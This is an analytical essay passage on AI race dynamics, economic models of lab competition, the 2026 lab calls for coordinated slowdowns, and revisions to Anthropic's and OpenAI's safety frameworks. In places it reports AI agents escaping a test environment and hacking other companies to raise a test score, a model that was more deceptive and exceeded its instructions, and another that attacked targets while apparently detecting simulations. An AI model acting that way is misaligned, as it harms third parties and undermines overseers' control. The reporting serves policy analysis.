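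Better evidence would come from labs' own records of staff hours, spending and delays before and after a duty took effect. Researchers could also compare when companies release the same models in the European Union, which has rules for general-purpose models, and elsewhere. Any extra delay in Europe would give a rough upper limit on how much those rules delay launches, since privacy law and other European rules could also contribute. Small developers would need separate figures, because an average dominated by frontier labs would hide the burden that worries Vance and Sacks.

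### Would getting ahead make a country safer?

On the third premise, Abiri sorts the dangers by when they are likely to arrive. Fake images and automated scams are already a problem. The usual remedies, such as labels recording an image's origin and liability for platforms, depend on law. Within a few years, AI could help people without specialist training make biological weapons, which strengthens the case for screening DNA orders and testing models before release. Later, a country might build a system that nobody can control or recall.

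This is a good argument for having some rules, but neither Vance nor the Action Plan proposed having none, and the plan called for stricter screening of DNA orders. Abiri mostly argues against racing without safeguards and does not estimate how much risk the particular changes of 2025 added. A defender of lighter rules could accept most of the dangers Abiri lists and still think the reporting duty did little about them.

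Abiri also answers the claim that democracies should build the most powerful AI first, so that it reflects their values. Abiri argues that other countries could steal or copy the system and remove its safeguards. The article's main example is that the weights of Meta's Llama 3 leaked within days, but its source describes the 2023 leak of an earlier Llama, and Meta published Llama 3 itself. This error doesn't undermine the point about theft. Parrack thinks American labs are not on track to protect their models from a hostile state, in which case a rival could take much of the lead overnight.

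Another argument for speed is that researchers can learn to control powerful models only by working with them. Abiri replies that researchers already have frontier models and still struggle to stop them from deceiving people. This shows that access is not enough, but it could still help, since some failures may appear only in more capable systems. Abiri's example of recombinant DNA research is more persuasive. In the 1970s, biologists paused some experiments, agreed on containment rules at the Asilomar conference in 1975, and then continued their research.

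The hope that innovation will produce defences has some support. Parrack calculates that, with nine times China's computing power, the United States could field several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker. But these defenders depend on wide use of existing models, and a country can use those models widely while its labs slow their work on the next ones, as Parrack recommends. A race to build stronger models could leave less computing power for defence.

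Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on probabilities that nobody has measured. For example, if lighter rules cut the chance of a Chinese lead from 30% to 25% but raised the chance of an AI catastrophe from 5% to 7%, they would be worthwhile only if a catastrophe were less than two and a half times as bad as a Chinese lead. Vance would probably expect a bigger gain and a smaller added risk, and Abiri the reverse. Settling the third premise would require estimates of both changes for a specific rule, and some agreement on how bad each outcome would be.

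Abiri's evidence that AI spreads quickly also weakens the case for purely national safety rules. If a Chinese lab publishes an equally capable model about three months after an American one, a US law that blocks a dangerous release delays public access to that capability by only about three months. That could be enough time to repair vulnerable software, but it would help much less against a biological threat that takes years to prepare for. A longer delay would require rules that also bind Chinese labs.

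## The view that competition and accidents also create demand for rules

A company that would like to be more careful but fears falling behind has a reason to want rules that also bind its rivals. Racing may also lead to accidents, and a visible accident can lead voters and politicians to support regulation. In both cases, race pressure would strengthen regulation while weakening company safeguards, so the two would fail together less often than the common-cause view implies.

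In 2026, the heads of the leading labs asked for shared limits. Economic models from the same year help identify when a company would want such limits purely out of self-interest.

### Why a racing company might want a common rule

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models several firms competing to be the first to build AGI. Each firm divides limited resources between safety and speed, which improves its chance of getting there first. Safety lowers the chance that the firm's AGI causes "doom", an existential catastrophe, but delays the AGI's arrival.

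If more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more into speed and less into safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. Above a critical market size, the firms keep racing even though they expect to lose from AGI on average. In an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), her policy school, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

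For example, suppose five equal firms are racing to build AGI, which has a 60% chance of causing a disaster whoever builds it. A safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, and every firm loses 100 in a disaster. Winning is then worth −20 on average, and losing is worth −60. A firm that stays out also gets −60 on average, because the others will build AGI anyway. A firm that competes has a one-in-five chance of winning and gets −52 on average, so it competes. If nobody built AGI, every firm would get 0. Each firm would therefore gain 52 from a rule that stopped all five, but would lose 8 by stopping alone.

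Bueno de Mesquita concludes that calls for industry-wide rules need not come from public spirit. This helps explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it. In the model, a firm can improve matters alone by convincingly committing to go slower, because its competitors then slow down too. A safety framework that a lab can rewrite in a day is a weak commitment, which is another reason to prefer a law.

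In the model, giving each firm more computing power always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if the market is below the critical size, because firms put enough of the extra power into safety, but more dangerous if the market is above it. Limiting computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with only a few labs. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, and a cautious publicly funded project could also help. Nobody has shown whether the real industry is above or below the critical size. Consolidation would also benefit the leading labs, so their support for it would be weak evidence that it improves safety.

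Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask whether companies could slow down without any government. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In the simplest case, where that risk is constant, two firms that are level earn more by keeping pace with safety than by racing forever once the risk exceeds

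(1 − g) × (α − β)

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed, and α − β is the rate at which both firms' profits grow if both race. If racing makes profits grow by 10% a year and safety advances at half of full speed, the threshold is a 5% annual risk of disaster.

Firms may not slow down even when all of them would be better off if they did. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the risk is low and slow down on their own when it is high. When the risk is in between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. A rule would help the companies most in this middle range, by assuring each that its rival will slow down. A firm that can hide new capabilities for longer can also build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so even a lab that wanted no limit on speed might want a rule on disclosure.

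### When competition does not reduce safety

In the working paper *AI Safety and Competition* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2026), Choi, Jeon and Menicucci find that a race to the bottom is only one of several possible outcomes. In their model, two companies each have a new AI product that may be unsafe. Each can release its product immediately, or test it for one period and release it if the test finds no problem. A sole seller earns 1 per period from a safe product and owes L in liability for an unsafe one. If only one company releases early and its product proves safe, it keeps a market share k of more than half after the other releases its own.

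Suppose the tests catch every unsafe product. If λ is the probability that a product is unsafe, an early release by one company earns (1 − λ) − λL in the first period. The interesting case is when this is a loss. The company weighs it against the gain from being first:

δ × (probability that both products are safe) × (k − ½)

where δ is the weight of the second period relative to the first. If the gain exceeds the loss, both companies release early whatever the other does, although they would earn more if both waited. This is what Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom. If the gain is between half the loss and the whole of it, they may both wait, or both release early for fear of missing out. If it is smaller still, both wait.

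For example, suppose each product is unsafe 20% of the time and L is 4.5, which makes the loss 0.1. Suppose also that both products are safe at once 72% of the time and that the two periods have equal weight.

| First company's later market share | Gain from being first | What the companies do |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.036 | Both test first |
| 60% | 0.072 | Both test first, or both release at once |
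| 70% | 0.144 | Both release at once |

In the last row, each company would earn 0.05 more if a rule made both wait, while in the first row both wait without a rule.

The two companies are more likely to release early when their products tend to have the same flaws. If one product is safe, the other probably is too, so the companies are more likely to end up sharing the market, and a head start is worth more. But if tests are also poor, shared flaws can instead lead each company to hold back and let the other find out whether the technology works, even when they would earn more if both released at once. The model also assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe product after one period with no further harm, which fits a faulty chatbot much better than a system that nobody can recall.

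Competition among a lab's customers can raise spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market in which one provider supplies a model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The agencies bear the cost of such accidents. The provider chooses how much safety training to pay for, and each agency bargains over its fee and can then add training of its own. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others, so each agency spends more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

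Competing agencies aim for more safety data than is best for the industry as a whole (the level a cartel would choose), and the size of the gap depends on the market. In Tsoy's formulas, if five agencies sell fairly similar services (a substitutability of 0.5) and accident costs halve when safety data doubles, each agency aims for about 53% more than that level. With two agencies, the excess is only 15%. But adding competitors also reduces profits, which can lower what each agency spends. In this example, each of the five aims for about 17% less data than each of the two.

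The provider may spend too little because it receives only part of the benefit. The agencies would jointly pay it to do more, but they bargain separately. A moderate legal minimum for the provider can therefore raise the whole industry's profits, which gives ordinary business customers a reason to support regulation. This result probably does not extend to catastrophic risks, which Tsoy's model leaves out, because a travel agency has good reason to pay for a chatbot that gives sound advice but very little reason to pay for one that refuses to help with a biological weapon.

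### What the labs asked for in 2026

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On July 28, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei and the Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark among the signatories.

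The letter's signatories wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, not an immediate slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They said no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", which is almost exactly the reasoning in the economic models. OpenAI endorsed the idea in a company statement, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording.

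In 2023, OpenAI leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" and might require global surveillance. On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman instead wrote that they would rather never build it than surrender humanity's control over its future. They proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a lab show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

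The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives the correct next word an average probability (geometric mean) of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. A lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity. Researchers often use its logarithm, called loss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's figures the week before. He acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position but thought shared safety measures were more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

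Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). It published its own loss curve in return and offered to work on shared measures, but argued against relying on loss alone. Loss describes a model after the first stage of training, in which it learns from text, but does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which it learns to solve problems and write code. A limit on loss would therefore miss much of what makes a model capable and push labs to do more reinforcement learning.

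In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, scores on a combined index of benchmarks rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading labs, a cap on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it holds, because labs that could no longer improve the first stage of training would put more effort into everything else.

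The companies have at least given something up in these exchanges. OpenAI revealed information about its progress, and says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Amodei said on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Labs can therefore slow down a little on their own, but six weeks is far shorter than the years of delay that racing labs would accept under a common rule in Gan's model, and none of the proposals binds a rival yet.

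### How an accident can lead to rules

People learn more from a visible failure than from a year without one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a voter sees a 20% chance that labs are bad at containing their models, and that an escape becomes public in 30% of years if they are bad at it but only 2% if they are good. One escape should raise the voter's estimate from 20% to 79%, while a year without one should lower it only to 15%. In the game between two countries, an escape raises d, the danger from light rules, which favours strict rules. An accident can also weaken companies' lobbying advantage, since people who would never write to a senator over $5 of expected harm may write about a break-in they have read about.

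In the clearest recent case, OpenAI revealed on July 21, 2026, that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and reached the open internet. They then hacked into at least two other companies: Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Modal Labs, which rents out computing power. Axios reports that the agents did this on their own initiative to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused some of its model training. He later said that developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt.

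The open letter appeared a week after the disclosure, but the incident did not start the campaign. Anthropic had asked for a pause mechanism seven weeks earlier, and Mowshowitz argues that the case for the letter was sound before anyone knew about the hack. The hack probably added signatures and made Altman more willing to speak. It is unclear whether race pressure caused the escape. A lab may build weaker test environments when it is in a hurry, but it would still have to test dangerous models somewhere if it had no rivals.

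Polls suggest that most Americans were already worried about AI. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, cites two that an AI agent found for its author. In February 2026, 63% told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% said too slowly. In October 2025, 53% told YouGov, in a poll for Yahoo News, that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity someday. Slanted questions are less of a concern here because the sponsors were a research centre and a news site, not campaigners for AI laws. But both polls came before the Hugging Face incident, so they cannot show its effect, and neither question was about whether companies should have to test models before release. Someone may think AI is advancing too quickly and still oppose a particular law, or never vote on the issue. To measure an accident's effect on support for a rule,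 pollsters would have to ask the same question about that rule before and after the accident.

The race also creates resistance to rules. In early September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and said nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him alongside warnings from the labs' own researchers. A summer of incidents and new capabilities had left both sides more alarmed, though about different things.

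An accident can lead to rules only if people hear about it. OpenAI disclosed the July escape itself, but Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, told Axios in September that the company still had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, and neither did other labs. Race pressure could discourage disclosure, because bad news helps rivals and may bring regulation. Rules that follow an accident also come too late for the first victims, which is tolerable when a company is hacked but much less so when a catastrophe leaves nobody able to pass laws.

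### Support for rules in general and opposition to particular ones

Many critics do not believe the companies. When OpenAI published policy ideas for superintelligence in April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that some critics saw the ideas as a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, said in September that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Bores cited OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

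An audit law that applied to every large lab selling in the state would also bind OpenAI's American rivals. OpenAI could still object that Chinese labs might escape it or that fifty state audit regimes would be wasteful, but a company that makes those arguments should be willing to support a strong federal or international rule.

Companies can also sincerely want rules but prefer weaker ones than the public needs. In the Toulouse paper, a company pays only its legal liability for a catastrophe, while society bears the full harm. The best rule for two rival companies together can therefore allow more risk than the best rule for everyone. Readers can learn little from a lab's support for "regulation" until the lab says how strict the rules should be.

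In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also override some state laws. Anthropic said this last provision was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

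The bill fits the critics' objection fairly well, but not completely. A company that wanted no rules would be unlikely to draft a law that lets the government block the company's own products, which American officials could not do under Biden's order. But the high bar in court matters more, because judges would have to find that a catastrophe was imminent. By the time the evidence was that strong, a racing lab might already have trained the model and used it to build the next one. A rule that applies so rarely would do little to reassure a careful lab that its rivals will slow down, and in the economic models, that reassurance is the main reason to want a rule. Anthropic's answer on state laws did not address this problem. Anthropic or OpenAI would provide better evidence of real demand for a common rule by backing a bill that set a binding limit on capability or speed before any danger was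 imminent, and by continuing to back it once Congress was close to a vote.

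## Do company safeguards weaken when rivals press and rules fall away?

At least one leading lab loosened its own limits in the same year that the leading labs asked for shared ones. Safety frameworks are useful evidence of whether safeguards are weakening, because companies publish new versions and usually explain the changes. But a company's practice can differ from its framework. A company can weaken a promise about future models while keeping every safeguard it already uses, and it can hold back a model that its framework would have let it release.

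### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted of if-then commitments. If a model gained a certain dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place. If they were not ready in time, it was to pause training and release. Anthropic called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In May 2025 it activated the third, ASL-3, which added classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests and answers) and stronger protection against theft. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

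The promise always had an exception. A footnote to the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, made the exception much wider by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would also make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act. This change came before Trump won the 2024 election, so the deregulation of 2025 cannot explain it.

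Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, went further. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Several old commitments moved from the first group to the second.

| | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready for a more dangerous model | Pause, unless the exception for rivals applies | No general duty to pause |
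| ASL-3 protections already in use | Required | Still required |
| Protecting model weights from state-backed thieves | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the industry |
| A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must explain how it has made the risk acceptable | No separate threshold |
| Public account of risk | Reports on capabilities and on safeguards | A Risk Report on overall danger every three to six months |
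| Outside review | Some expert input | Full review, but only for very capable models and heavily redacted reports |

The rewrite also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the risks the policy covers. It removed the policy's references to cyber operations too, which had been under assessment but were never a formal category. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may now consider these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Later that year, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its models had breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

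### Rivals, missing rules and unclear tests

When Anthropic (2026) announced its new policy, it gave three reasons why the old one would not work for more capable models. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate was "anti-regulatory", and one company would find it very hard to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. For example, RAND had judged that security against the most capable state attackers was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

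The second reason is direct evidence that government inaction led a company to loosen its policy. Anthropic says it had hoped that, by the time models became this dangerous, governments would be helping to put in place safeguards that no company could manage alone. Instead, policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little progress at the federal level. Anthropic had been counting on future rules, and it loosened its own policy when they did not come. Revoking Biden's order had not freed the company from any duty to pause.

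The policy document puts more weight on rivals, with Anthropic describing the change as a response to "a collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore acted on an expectation, and no particular advance by a competitor explains the date of the change.

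Competition and the lack of a common rule are hard to separate as causes. Pausing alone was dangerous mostly because rivals could carry on, and they could carry on because no law bound every lab. By Anthropic's account, the promise became too hard to keep because the company faced competition without a common rule.

This is also Anthropic's explanation of its own retreat, and it is more comfortable for a company to blame politicians and competitors than to admit that a promise had become inconvenient. Some of the reasons for the change have nothing to do with politics or competition. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. That flaw and thresholds that nobody can measure would be worth fixing in any political climate, so part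 of the rewrite might well have happened anyway.

### When Anthropic would still wait

Version 3.0 has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. These commitments mostly concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
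| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments requires Anthropic to wait when it is level with a careless rival, which is the dangerous case in the race models. The first applies only while Anthropic is well ahead. The second requires strong evidence about all the relevant competitors, so it no longer applies if even one lab is careless. If Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of getting such evidence about each of four competitors, it would have evidence about all four only 41% of the time. Its duty to delay therefore weakens as race pressure grows, much as Armstrong and colleagues predicted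 for a leader whose rivals catch up.

By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a sentence, added in April, that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix does not cover. This is much weaker than the old promise, and Anthropic describes the April changes as mostly clarifications. A more substantive change lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, demand an outside review of a Risk Report and requires the Trust to approve the reviewers. But the July version lets Anthropic limit access to the fully unredacted reports to as few as 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could read them, so more people could object to what the public version left out.

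Anthropic also changed the definition of a highly capable model twice. Under the July version, a model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if AI progress doubles in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling is a demanding standard, because if ordinary progress multiplied the effective computing power behind a model by 9 in a year, doubled progress would multiply it by 81. Steady or slowing progress does not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI, because Anthropic argues that such a trend would probably continue rather than speed up. This is a reasonable test for runaway progress, but the same definition determines when full outside review becomes compulsory and when the promises to delay apply, and Anthropic can revise it again.

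### Whether the old promise was worth much

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. They think that if Anthropic could not build the required safeguards in time, it could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and then invoke the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third option, because a company that relies on an exception has a reason to argue that its own model adds little danger. They also doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused. If they are right, the rewrite gave up less protection than the old text seemed to offer.

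But a promise can be useful even if the company would probably break it. Breaking it would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps attention from regulators, while a Risk Report that admits to high risk is unlikely to cause as much alarm. Anthropic says the old policy also pushed it to develop better classifiers, because the company treated them as a requirement for launching new models. In place of that requirement, Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals on which it grades its own progress. Missing a goal would be embarrassing but would not stop a launch.

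Anthropic could have done more, even by its own reasoning. Williams and Freund argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation, although they recognise that the political climate makes this difficult. They also suggest commitments that would put it at little disadvantage in a race, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases a model above a certain capability. Competition therefore hardly explains why Anthropic has not made these commitments.

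Williams and Freund also feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding transparency. OpenAI had already written an exception for rivals into its own framework ten months before the rewrite.

### OpenAI's exception for rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two danger levels. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model could open new routes to severe harm, so it needs safeguards during development as well. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that the company may adjust these requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

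OpenAI set itself four conditions for lowering its standards in response to a rival. It would have to confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The public acknowledgement is a check, because outsiders would know that OpenAI had lowered its standards. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds, because once a rival has released a dangerous model, a second one may add fairly little danger. That makes the condition easiest to meet when the rival has been most reckless. If every lab reasoned this way, one reckless release could lower standards across the industry.

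The exception matters less if the requirements were already vague. In AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic of the labs' safety practices calls the 2025 version clearly better than the old one, partly because it covers misbehaviour by models that OpenAI uses internally. But the new version does not say how confident OpenAI must be that a safeguard works, and the critic concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment".

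There is no sign that OpenAI has used the exception. It had an obvious opportunity in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. By September 1 it was sure that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model to get this rating, and OpenAI responded by requiring stronger safeguards.

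OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by then. It announced the rewrite on August 18, four weeks after disclosing the Hugging Face break-in, and said that models were approaching danger levels it had mostly defined in 2023. It promised stronger monitoring throughout development and earlier safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. If that applied to all of a lab's work, the lab would get about a sixth less done with the same chips, which is a substantial handicap in a race.

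OpenAI does not seem to have published the new framework by early December, so the April 2025 exception formally still stands. Whether the new framework keeps the exception will be informative, because OpenAI is now stricter in practice than the exception requires. The law also requires some of its safeguards. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices meet new requirements in California and the European Union, and said the Preparedness Framework went beyond them.

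### The July 2026 index

Tegmark's Future of Life Institute grades AI companies' safety policies in its AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers assessed nine companies and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

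Anthropic still came first, with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Elon Musk's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. These grades don't clearly show that companies further behind in the race take less care, since Meta was also behind and moved up from sixth place to fourth. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, whose customers can add their own safety controls. Four companies, including all three that failed, did not answer the institute's survey and may have done more than the reviewers could see.

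The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and its panel included prominent researchers who share its concerns, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Reviewers with different views might have given higher grades. The finding about pause commitments depends less on the panel's opinions, because anyone can compare two versions of a published policy. For Anthropic, that comparison supports the finding.

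The index cannot show why four competitors changed their policies in the same direction. They may have felt the same race pressure or stopped expecting the same rules. They may also have copied each other, or found separately that nobody could measure the thresholds they had written. The index also relies largely on public documents, so it covers what companies promise much better than how they handle a particular model.

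### People in an experimental race

An experiment can at least show how people behave when speed and safety conflict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people recruited online competed in pairs, each playing a company developing a technology. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. Choosing Unsafe also immediately earned a player 2.4 points against a rival who chose Safe and 2 against one who chose Unsafe, while choosing Safe earned 1 and 0.6.

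From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. But a winner, unlike a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything, including the points from earlier rounds. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

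These rules give the following average scores for one player in a nine-round race:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | One Unsafe choice against a rival who is always Safe | Both always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 7 |

A single Unsafe choice is enough to take the whole prize from a careful rival, and it earns almost as much at the highest risk level as at the lowest. But if both players keep answering Unsafe with Unsafe, they do very badly at the two higher risk levels.

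Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, and the data supported none of them. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, perhaps because the reward for getting slightly ahead was nearly the same in both groups. Their general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

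The more interesting results come from analyses the researchers designed afterwards, so they need confirmation. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent's last move. When a player was level with the opponent and had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent raised the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by 83% to 90%, depending on the analysis.

The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates suggest that those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe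 again.

Copying a rival's last move looks a lot like the exceptions in the labs' frameworks. OpenAI's clause lets it relax after a competitor does, although it would still have to stay somewhat safer. The experiment suggests that people drift into this pattern without any policy telling them to. But every participant had a competitor, so the results cannot show how much more careful people would be without one. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas a lab can endanger everyone. That could make real companies less careful than the participants. On the other hand, companies have reputations, employees and lawyers, and they can talk to each other and to governments. The study is therefore better evidence that carelessness can spread between rivals than that it does spread between labs. (Han received funding for this research from the Future of Life Institute.)

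In a follow-up study, *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game and found no common strategy. Some models recalled the rules but lost track of the score, and rewording the game could change their choices. These results are weak evidence of how people or companies would behave.

### Stricter practice at OpenAI

OpenAI's actions in the second half of 2026 mostly went against what race pressure alone would predict. In August it paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, along with many research projects on Astra and cybersecurity, until they could meet a tougher security standard, as Axios reported.

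Then, on September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions to finish a task.

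The decision had a commercial cost. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that it came a day before OpenAI's event for developers, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson expects some people to dismiss the decision as a publicity stunt but finds that unconvincing, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold GPT-6.1 back, however. It was an update to a model that customers already had, so OpenAI gave up less than it would have by holding back a new generation. Businesses are also unlikely to want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. A model that behaved well for paying customers but could help an expert build a weapon would be a harder test of restraint. OpenAI had also spent the summer explaining how its agents had broken into other companies,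 and another incident could have hurt it more than a late release.

The company's standards had not kept every troublesome model off the market either. On the day OpenAI confirmed the decision, the UK AI Security Institute reported on GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, for example by using fake identities to deceive software developers. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

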